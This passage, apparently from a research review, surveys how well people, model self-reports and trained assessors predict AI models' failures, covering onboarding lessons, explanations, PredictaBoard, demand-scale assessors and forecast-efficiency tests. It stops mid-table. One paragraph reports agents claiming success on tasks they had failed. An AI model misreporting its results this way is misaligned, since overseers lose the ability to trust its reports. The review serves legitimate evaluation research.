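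At the end of the experiment, only 55% of participants chose the best policy when the AI had a name and a human manner, and 34% delegated every problem to it. When the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal "black box", 73% chose the best policy. The human manner seems to have encouraged people to assume that an AI better at one kind of problem must be better at both. However, the pattern was unusually easy to learn, because there were two labelled categories, feedback was immediate and the system never changed.

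Two other studies suggest that people are slow to stop assuming that an AI system has a single general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes similar "stickiness", in which people applied beliefs formed on one task to another.

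People may also learn less from an AI system's record than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successful and failed predictions, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised participants' expectations most when they believed the forecaster was human.

None of these experiments followed people who had used one system for months, and none had experts predict, question by question, where a named model of late 2026 would fail. Long experience could help, because some failures recur on the same kinds of task. For example, the models repeatedly failed the same CAPTCHA puzzles. But users learn only from the errors they notice, and those who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones may count many failures as successes and become more confident in a model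 without getting better at predicting its mistakes.

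## Whether training or explanations improve people's predictions

Untrained people predict model errors poorly, but perhaps only because nobody has told them what to look for. Researchers have tried studying a model's record to teach users where it fails, and having the model explain its answers so that users can work out how it will handle other questions.

### Lessons about a model's weak spots

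Teaching users where a model fails takes four steps. Researchers find groups of questions that the model often gets wrong, describe each group in words, teach the descriptions to users, and test whether the users do better. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to carry out all four steps for a language model.

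The program places similar questions or pictures close together in a mathematical space. It then searches for neighbourhoods where people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it. A language model drafts a description of each neighbourhood, and the program finds examples that don't fit the draft and has the model revise it. For pictures of empty highways at night, the first draft didn't mention that the roads were empty, but the description did after two rounds of counterexamples. In a lesson, a participant tries one example, learns whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the description and advice for the whole neighbourhood.

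Mozannar and colleagues tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people spotted traffic lights in blurred road pictures with the help of an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with the help of GPT-3.5.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
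| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, no lessons, advice shown during the test | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons helped with traffic lights but not with exam questions. The descriptions may have contributed little even to the traffic-light gain, because some were too vague to use. One begins "various scenes of city streets and highways", which fits most of the pictures. People who received feedback on examples but no descriptions reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than no training, but it was also not significantly worse than the full lessons.

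For the exam questions, they suggest that GPT-3.5's own explanations had already done some of the work, because they often admitted uncertainty.

### Which failures are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out which step had let the exam lessons down. Perhaps GPT-3.5's errors formed no pattern worth teaching. A useful pattern should account for many of the model's errors, and the model should fail often where the pattern applies. They measure these two properties as

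coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The table compares three possible warnings. Lift is the error rate in the group divided by the overall error rate of 20%.

| The question involves | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
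| several steps | 160 | 440 | 80% | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| fractions | 30 | 30 | 15% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Roman numerals | 6 | 2 | 3% | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The warning about fractions is the best one to teach. A user who followed the warning about multi-step problems would give up 440 right answers to avoid 160 wrong ones, and the warning about Roman numerals is usually correct but rarely applies.

Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by the datasets' existing labels and counted only groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means that the model gets at least one question in three wrong. In MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, five skills met this requirement for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. Among the exam questions, every mathematics subject qualified for GPT-3.5,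 so together they cover 100% of its mathematics errors, but a user could learn from this only to distrust GPT-3.5 on mathematics exams.

Since there were patterns to teach, Stringham and colleagues next tested whether automatic methods could find them. Another language model scored how closely the generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

| Method | GPT-3.5, school mathematics | GPT-3.5, mathematics exams | GPT-3.5, health exams |
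|---|---|---|---|
| Show GPT-4o the errors and ask what they share | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Mozannar and colleagues' program | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |

A description that scores 4 is usually good enough to teach, but one that scores 3 often omits something important. For abstract algebra, Mozannar and colleagues' program wrote a description beginning "complex mathematical problem-solving", which scored 3. Stringham and colleagues told the program how many patterns to look for, an advantage it would not have in practice.

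They suggest that the exam lessons may have failed because the descriptions were poor. That is doubtful, because Mozannar and colleagues had given their program the subject names for that study, and most of the resulting descriptions were clear, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience." Stringham and colleagues' own experiment used the same descriptions and got a better result.

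### Predictions before and after the lessons

In their experiment, 20 participants were shown 20 exam questions and said for each one whether they would use GPT-3.5, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the lessons and judged the same questions again in a new order. Eighteen participants improved. If the lessons had no effect, a difference this large would turn up in about one in 1,100 such studies (p = 0.0009). The effect size was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention.

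The average hides big differences between subjects.

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Questions that no lesson covers | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants predicted 16 failures on moral scenarios before the lessons and only three afterwards, although no lesson mentioned them. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied to them the lesson that GPT-3.5 usually does well on sociology. A correct lesson can therefore make predictions worse when people apply it to a related subject.

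The overall gain is also less impressive than it looks from the p-value. Five of the 20 questions matched no lesson, and participants got these right by recognising that none applied. They could hardly have done that before seeing the lessons, which explains their initial score of 0% on these questions. A rise of 63 points on a quarter of the test adds about 16 points to the average. The overall gain was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the rest, so these five questions may account for most of it.

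Stringham and colleagues write that they scored participants on whether they chose the correct options "based on the onboarding", which suggests that the answer key came from the lessons rather than from GPT-3.5's actual answers. If so, the experiment shows that people can learn a rule about a model and apply it, but it doesn't show how well the rule predicts the model's errors on particular questions.

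The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after a pilot with online workers went badly. GPT-3.5 got about 31% of these exam questions wrong. A current model would make far fewer errors on them, and there might be no group with an error ratio near 0.5.

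### Why foresight may not make a team more accurate

Suppose a user learns, correctly, that a model gets only 45% of anatomy questions right. If the user would get 40% right without help, ignoring the model makes things worse. When a user switches from the model's answers to their own on some group of questions, the team's accuracy changes by

share of questions in the group × (user's accuracy − model's accuracy)

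where both accuracies are for that group. If anatomy makes up 10% of the questions, this user loses half a point. A better user who gets 60% right gains 1.5 points, which is still too little for Mozannar and colleagues' exam study to detect, since its averages had standard errors of about 1.7 points.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks. People and the AI were equally good at spotting traffic lights, so knowing which of them to trust helped. On the exam questions, people scored 20 points lower than the AI, and there may have been few subjects where their own answers were better. The readers that Steyvers and colleagues studied had the same trouble replacing a doubtful answer.

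Team accuracy also doesn't capture some benefits of predicting a model's errors. A user who expects a wrong answer can ask a specialist or leave the question unanswered, but these experiments allowed neither. Stringham and colleagues don't resolve how to help people who know they shouldn't use the model but can't do the task themselves.

### Explanations from the model

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 student volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without and then with its explanation. (Anyone who knows the right answer to a yes/no question and can predict the model's answer has also predicted whether it will fail.)

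With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions per phase, a two-point rise could easily be chance. People who check only the cases they feel unsure about would therefore check far fewer cases after reading explanations but make almost as many mistakes.

Explanations improved predictions when they stated a rule that also settled the follow-up question, and worsened them when they included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. When a follow-up changed an assumption behind the original question, participants were right 36% of the time before reading the explanation and 40% after, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

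Language models doing the same task seemed to gain much more from the explanations, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, but unlike the volunteers, they could decline to guess, which counted as an error. In one condition, GPT-3.5 guessed on 57% of questions without explanations and 91% with them, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer better evidence that explanations contain useful information. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case. The benefit of an explanation is

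(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

so a rise from 70% to 80% closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction. Explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, depending on the model. They also misled all five predictors in 5% to 15% of cases. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men and said that it followed a principle of not intervening. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men to save four women.

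Tools that read a model's internal state have not done better so far. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of odd behaviour from several models and tested which changes to the prompt stopped it. For instance, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the effects of such changes. None of three tools for reading the models' internal states improved its predictions. The tools often picked up both the misleading feature and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them.

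Explanations are therefore most useful for forming guesses to test. A user who suspects that a detail is misleading a model can change that detail and ask again, which is more reliable than predicting the result.

### How long a lesson lasts

Lessons about a model's weak spots can become outdated when a new version is released. Five school mathematics skills qualified as weak spots for GPT-3.5, but only one skill did for GPT-4o, so at least four of the original five no longer qualified. New weaknesses can also appear. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbeLLM* that models' errors shift as the models develop, so a fixed set of test questions can miss new errors. Lessons based on those questions would miss them too.

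Outdated reassurance is more dangerous than an outdated warning, which mostly leads users to check needlessly. Updates can break things that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. One version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 that the old one had solved. How often an update makes results worse can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash as a judge of search results, 4.8% of judgments got worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

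*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) proposes a strict standard for updates, under which the new version must be right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. A single new error in those cases violates the standard, even if average accuracy improves.

Users may not notice that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) switched between two face-recognition models without telling the people using them to identify historical photographs, and those people had difficulty detecting the change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes earlier findings that human-AI teams do substantially worse after a model update and recover as users relearn what to expect.

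*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes issuing new descriptions with each new model. Finding the patterns in a new model's behavior can be cheap, since Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations cost one or two dollars each. Retraining users may be harder, since Stringham and colleagues' sessions took up to 75 minutes and Claude Fable 5.1 had a successor after about ten weeks. None of these studies taught people the weak spots of one language model and then tested those people on the next model.

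## Statistical methods for predicting failures

To predict failures, a computer can search thousands of a model's graded answers, far more than a regular user will read, for what the wrong ones have in common. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the example of the six self-driving cars, argues that this kind of prediction should be its own research field.

### What makes a system predictable

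The proposal defines predictability as the extent to which "validity indicators" can be anticipated. These are measurable outcomes such as correctness, safety, fairness or response time. Predicting these indicators is different from predicting the output itself. A company that orders a marketing speech from an AI system may want surprising wording but still want to know beforehand whether the speech will be offensive.

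For a single system, the definition can be written as

Q = min E[ S(p̂(i), v) ], taken over all forecasters p̂ in a set F

Here i is a task, v is 1 if the system succeeds at it and 0 if it fails, p̂(i) is the forecast, and S is a penalty such as the Brier score. F contains every forecasting method that stays within given limits on data and computing power. Q is the score of the best method in F, and a lower Q means a more predictable system.

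Like efficiency, predictability in this sense depends on who is predicting. The two cars whose results depend on both fog and bends in the road are easy to predict for a method that can use both features, but hard for one that can use only one. Some unpredictability remains no matter what resources the predictor has. If a model has a 70% chance of success on every task and outcomes are otherwise random, the best forecast is always 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

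According to the proposal, other things being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system, since they can avoid using it where it would fail. Its stronger claim is that predictability should take priority over performance.

The stronger claim is hard to defend. The proposal acknowledges that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so it recommends balancing predictability with performance. But even a sensible balance can favour the less predictable system. Suppose model X gets 95% of questions right and its errors are random, while model Y gets 60% right and its user can foresee every error and skip those questions. A right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses c points, and a skipped question scores zero. X averages 0.95 − 0.05c points per question and Y averages 0.60, so X is better whenever a wrong answer loses fewer than seven points.

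The weaker claim seems right if the user has a better way to handle the tasks that the system would fail. But an attacker can also use forecasts of failures to find inputs that make a system fail.

### Training an assessor

An assessor is a separate statistical model that predicts whether a particular AI system will answer a question correctly. To build one, researchers run the AI system on a large set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They turn each question into a list of numbers, called features, and fit a classifier that uses the features to estimate the probability of a right answer. They then test the classifier on questions it was not trained on.

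The easiest test for an assessor uses new questions from the same tasks as its training questions. A harder test uses tasks left out of training, and an even harder one uses entire benchmarks left out of training. Users' questions rarely come from a benchmark, so the harder tests are a better guide to how an assessor would do in practice.

An assessor of this kind uses only the question, so it can make a forecast before anyone runs the AI system, and a fluent but wrong answer can't mislead it. But most assessors are built for one AI system, and a new version of that system requires a new set of marked answers.

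### Scoring a model and its assessor together

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) score a model and its assessor as a pair, because an assessor whose model always fails would rank first on accuracy alone just by predicting failure every time. The assessor rejects questions the model seems likely to get wrong. The pair's score, called the predictably valid region, is the share of questions it can keep while the error rate among them stays within a chosen limit.

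Suppose two models each answer ten questions. The table lists each model's results from its assessor's most confident forecast to its least confident.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Model A gets eight of the ten questions right, but its assessor ranks them no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). Model B gets only six right, but its assessor ranks nearly all the errors last (an AUC of 0.96). If the user can tolerate a 20% error rate, they can use A on all ten questions. They can use B on the first seven in its ranking, which include one error, but adding the eighth would raise the error rate to 25%. If the limit is 10%, they can use A on only the first question, because its second answer is wrong and the error rate never gets back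 down to 10%, but they can use B on the first five.

The better pair therefore depends on how many errors the user can accept. The calculation also uses the marked answers to find the best cut-off. Someone with new questions would have to choose the cut-off beforehand, and might end up with more errors than planned.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and used assessors to predict which questions each model would get wrong. They built the assessors by combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. Most assessors did about as well as random guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. When assessors rejected questions to keep a model's error rate on the rest below 20%, the best pairs kept a good share of the questions, but they kept far fewer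 at a 10% limit. At limits stricter than 5%, every pair kept almost no questions. Results were worse on a different benchmark, where different pairs performed best.

These assessors were simple baselines for other researchers to beat. The results show that even the most accurate model in the study, at 75%, can be nearly useless to someone who needs 99% accuracy and has only a weak assessor.

### Rating what each question demands

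A better assessor may need better features. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had described each question's difficulty with a single number, based on how many people would fail it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use 18. (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had posted a preprint with the same title, which gives results for each model.)

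Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or keeping track of what other people believe, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can meet a level 3 demand and one in 10,000 can meet a level 5 demand. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

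GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written rubric for each scale with examples at every level. Five of the researchers rated a sample of the questions and settled large disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to measure a model's abilities. For each scale, they take the questions that rate no higher on any other scale and plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems typically rated 2 or lower on these scales, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems rated about 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks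 are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so someone who knew only that the model "can reason" would have predicted one of these results badly.

Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with an assessor that used embeddings (numbers that represent the question's words) and with a small LLaMA model they trained to predict success from the question's text. The table gives averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probability and the observed success rate, so lower is better.

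| Test questions | | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | AUC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| From new tasks | AUC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | AUC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than the trained LLaMA model does, but they are better calibrated. Their advantage is clearest on new benchmarks, where the embeddings do slightly worse than chance. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, fitting an assessor to the ratings takes four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the LLaMA model.

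The averages hide a large drop for o1, which reasons at length before answering, as today's leading models do. The AUC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while the AUC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's drop partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Today's leading models would fail even fewer of these questions, so an assessor would have fewer errors to learn from. The scales also cover only text, so they leave out errors like the miscounted coffee mugs.

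Microsoft reports on its web page about ADeLe that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the method's AUC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the share of predictions that were correct.

Two papers build on the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces the rule of thumb about one person in 100 with estimates of the share of the world's population that could answer each question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to cover a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

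### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

An assessor can get a high AUC just by separating hard kinds of question from easy ones. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so an assessor that identified only which benchmark a question came from would rank many failures correctly. This may partly explain why the baselines in PredictaBoard, which had to rank questions within one benchmark, did so much worse.

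The same problem affects forecasts about agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts which programming tasks an agent will complete, using item response theory, a method from exam design. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty β, and the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

The usual method can estimate β only for questions that somebody has already attempted. *Agent psychometrics* instead predicts β from features of the task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that this method had an AUC of 0.841 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A version that used only the problem statement reached 0.786.

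Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that such figures can be high even when a forecaster cannot tell which attempts at a given task will fail. In one example, an agent tried two tasks ten times each, completing one task nine times and the other once. A forecaster who gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task the AUC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same forecast. In the larger collections they studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to calculate the AUC were between attempts at different tasks or by different models.

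They then tested tools that monitor an agent's attempt at a task and predict early whether it will fail. When comparing attempts by the same model at the same task, these tools had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Stopping attempts early would save resources only with an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The signals of failure became stronger later in an attempt, when stopping it would save less.

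This is less discouraging for someone deciding which tasks to give to a model. In two of the collections, a model tried each of 500 tasks ten times. About 59% of tasks in one collection and 65% in the other had the same outcome all ten times. For most tasks, the outcome depended much more on the task than on luck, so a forecaster who could judge the task wouldn't need to know anything about the particular attempt.

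### Signals from the model itself

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the model. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids the model to solve a mathematics problem and asks for its chance of success, from 0 to 100. The prompt also includes a difficulty score for the problem, so the model could forecast well by converting that score into a chance of success, even if it has no special information about its own weaknesses.

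Models' stated confidence is often too high, and their answers to other questions may predict failures better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability and the effort the task required. Each model's most informative rating had a higher AUC than confidence did, by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 points depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Some of that gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. But effort was the best rating most often, especially on reasoning tasks, so the gain is probably not all due to chance.

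Difficulty ratings predicted failures much less well on a graduate economics exam. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 60 problems to 38 models and separately asked them to rate each problem's difficulty without solving it. Each problem also had a second version with an irrelevant passage added. The table groups the problems by each model's rating of the original version.

| Model's rating of the problem | Correct, original | Correct, with irrelevant passage |
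|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The ratings identified the hardest problems but were of little use for predicting accuracy on the rest. Their correlation with accuracy was only −0.185, although accuracy varied widely, with the models' average success on a single original problem ranging from 0.3% to 98.7%. A reviewer who checked only the answers to the problems rated hardest, about 17% of the total, would find about 27% of the errors on the original versions.

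The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on the problems that models had rated easiest. Models got more problems wrong when the passage was added, yet they rated these versions 0.18 points easier than the originals on the ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). A user who relied on these ratings would therefore get no warning of this kind of failure, and might even be reassured.

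Other signals don't require the model to describe itself. A language model assigns a probability to each token of the text it reads, and unusual wording gets a low probability. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used these probabilities to predict, before the model answered, whether it would make errors on idioms and other figurative language. The method beat standard baselines on five datasets. For larger models, the useful information was in particular phrases, while for smaller ones it was spread over the whole text. It makes sense that this method works for failures that begin with misreading a phrase, but it is less likely to help with the car-wash question, where every word is ordinary.

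An agent's own report on a finished task is too unreliable to replace a forecast of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines cases in which agents reported success on tasks they had failed. In a test of customer-service agents, they did this in 3% of their failures in the telecoms part and 45% to 48% in other parts. Simple classifiers trained on past records detected these false reports better than language models acting as judges did.

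### Assessors compared with people

No published study appears to have compared people with a trained assessor at predicting the same model's success on the same questions before seeing its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest this comparison for future work. They mention a 2024 online challenge in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's successes, but the challenge used different questions from their study.

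The AUC of 0.84 from Zhou and colleagues is not comparable with the figures of about 0.59 for the readers that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The readers judged answers they had already seen, on questions chosen to cover the whole range of the model's confidence. The assessor in the Zhou study was tested on a mixture of very easy and very hard benchmarks, which makes ranking easier. People given that mixture might also do well, since many could guess that a 2024 model would do better at date arithmetic than at advanced chemistry.

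The closest comparisons tested people against the models' own signals on the same questions, with mixed results. Readers did worse than the models' internal probabilities in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, but experts did better than the models' ratings in the study by Sehwag and colleagues. Neither study included a trained assessor.

Even a very good assessor would not show that unaided people can predict failures. The assessor built by Zhou and colleagues learns from thousands of marked answers by the model whose failures it predicts, and few users have that data. It also combines 19 numbers for every question. Researchers rating questions by hand usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 of them on one scale. At that speed, rating one question on all 18 scales would take 11 to 22 minutes, often longer than checking the answer would.

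If an assessor predicts failures well, the failures follow a pattern, and people might be able to learn a simpler version of it. In the preprint, six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set, and the rubrics are in plain language. A person could learn to ask whether a question needs rare knowledge or many steps of reasoning. However, none of these studies taught people the scales and then tested how well those people predicted failures.

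An expert using an assessor is a different observer from the same expert working alone, so a model could be efficient relative to the expert alone but not relative to the expert with the assessor. The expert would still have to work out the direction of each error.

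## How to test whether an AI system is efficient relative to experts

An AI system is epistemically efficient relative to a group of experts if they can't predict the direction of its errors within a domain. Economists have long tested forecasts for a similar property. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, write that the key property of an optimal forecast is that nobody can predict its errors from the information available at the time of the forecast. They call a forecast partially optimal if this holds for some of that information, and fully optimal if it holds for all of it. Nobody can test for full optimality, because there is always more information to try. Efficiency relative to a named group of experts is a kind of partial optimality, so researchers can test for it.

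### Recording forecasts and corrections

The testers first choose a domain, such as European elections over the next six months, and decide who the experts are and what tools they may use. Experts who can question the AI system may find biases they would miss with only a list of its past forecasts. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines tests of whether an examiner could tell real outcomes from outcomes generated by the predictions. The tests get stricter as the examiner gets more access to the predictor.

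The testers then record the AI system's forecasts. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the experts mark each forecast as too high, too low or neither. Once a first batch of questions has resolved, the testers estimate how much to correct forecasts with each kind of mark. They apply those corrections to a second batch of forecasts and check whether accuracy improves. If it improves by more than luck would explain, the system was not efficient relative to those experts.

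A simpler count works for numerical estimates, such as the cost of a building. Suppose experts mark 50 estimates as too high, and the true figure is lower in 33 cases. By chance, they would be right at least that often about one time in 60. Diebold and Lopez recommend this "sign test" for short records because it doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve. The test assumes that a good estimate is too high about half the time, which isn't true of every quantity. If a few projects have enormous overruns, a correct estimate of the average cost will be too high for most projects.

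### A calibrated forecast with a predictable bias

Suppose an AI system says 70% on each of 1,000 questions, and the experts mark 200 of these forecasts as too high.

| | Questions | Events that occurred | Share | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "too high" | 200 | 124 | 62% | 70% |
| Not marked | 800 | 576 | 72% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% |

Overall, the AI is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts in the marked group are 8 points too high. If the marks meant nothing, the share in a group of 200 would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about 7 times in 1,000.

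Calibration depends on how one groups the questions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecaster as calibrated for a grouping if the stated probability matches the true rate within each group. The AI in the example is calibrated if all 1,000 questions form one group, but not if the experts divide them into two. An efficient system would have to be calibrated for every grouping the experts could produce in advance.

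Changing the forecasts to 62% for the marked questions and 72% for the rest lowers the Brier score only from 0.2100 to 0.2084, because the score squares the errors (0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016). But a gambler who could bet against the marked events at the AI's odds would pay 30 cents for a 38% chance of winning a dollar, an average profit of 8 cents per bet.

The figure of 0.0016 overstates how much the experts' marks help, because the corrections are calculated from the same outcomes used to score them. Even meaningless marks would seem to lower the score by about 0.0004 on average, since the observed share in each group is almost never exactly 70%. If the true rates are 62% and 72%, corrections estimated from these 1,000 questions would lower the score on new questions by about 0.0012.

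*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that doesn't require estimating a correction. The test pairs cases that look alike to an algorithm, swaps the experts' judgments within randomly chosen pairs, and recalculates the experts' accuracy. If, over many repetitions, the swapped judgments are rarely as accurate as the original ones, the experts must be using information that the algorithm doesn't use. Pairing cases by an AI system's forecast tests whether experts add anything to that forecast. In the example, every forecast is 70%, so any two questions could form a pair.

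Alur and colleagues applied the test to physicians' decisions to admit or discharge emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that these decisions drew on information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

### Why equal accuracy is not efficiency

The value of a second opinion depends on whether its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose an AI system and an expert both make unbiased numerical estimates. Let σA and σH be the standard deviations of their errors and ρ the correlation between those errors. A combined estimate gives weight w to the human and 1 − w to the AI. Bates and Granger worked out the best weight in 1969, and Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, gives their result, which in this notation is

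w = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

The variance of the combined error is then

σA²σH²(1 − ρ²) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

The expert's weight is zero only when ρ = σA/σH. This happens, for example, when the expert's estimate is the AI's estimate plus unrelated noise.

If the AI and the expert are equally accurate, σA/σH is 1, so the AI is efficient only if they make exactly the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging their estimates would cut the error variance by 20%. If the AI is less accurate than the expert, σA/σH is above 1, and the AI can't be efficient because a correlation can't exceed 1.

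The table shows what happens when the expert's typical error is twice the AI's (σA = 1, σH = 2).

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the expert | Variance of combined error | Reduction from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
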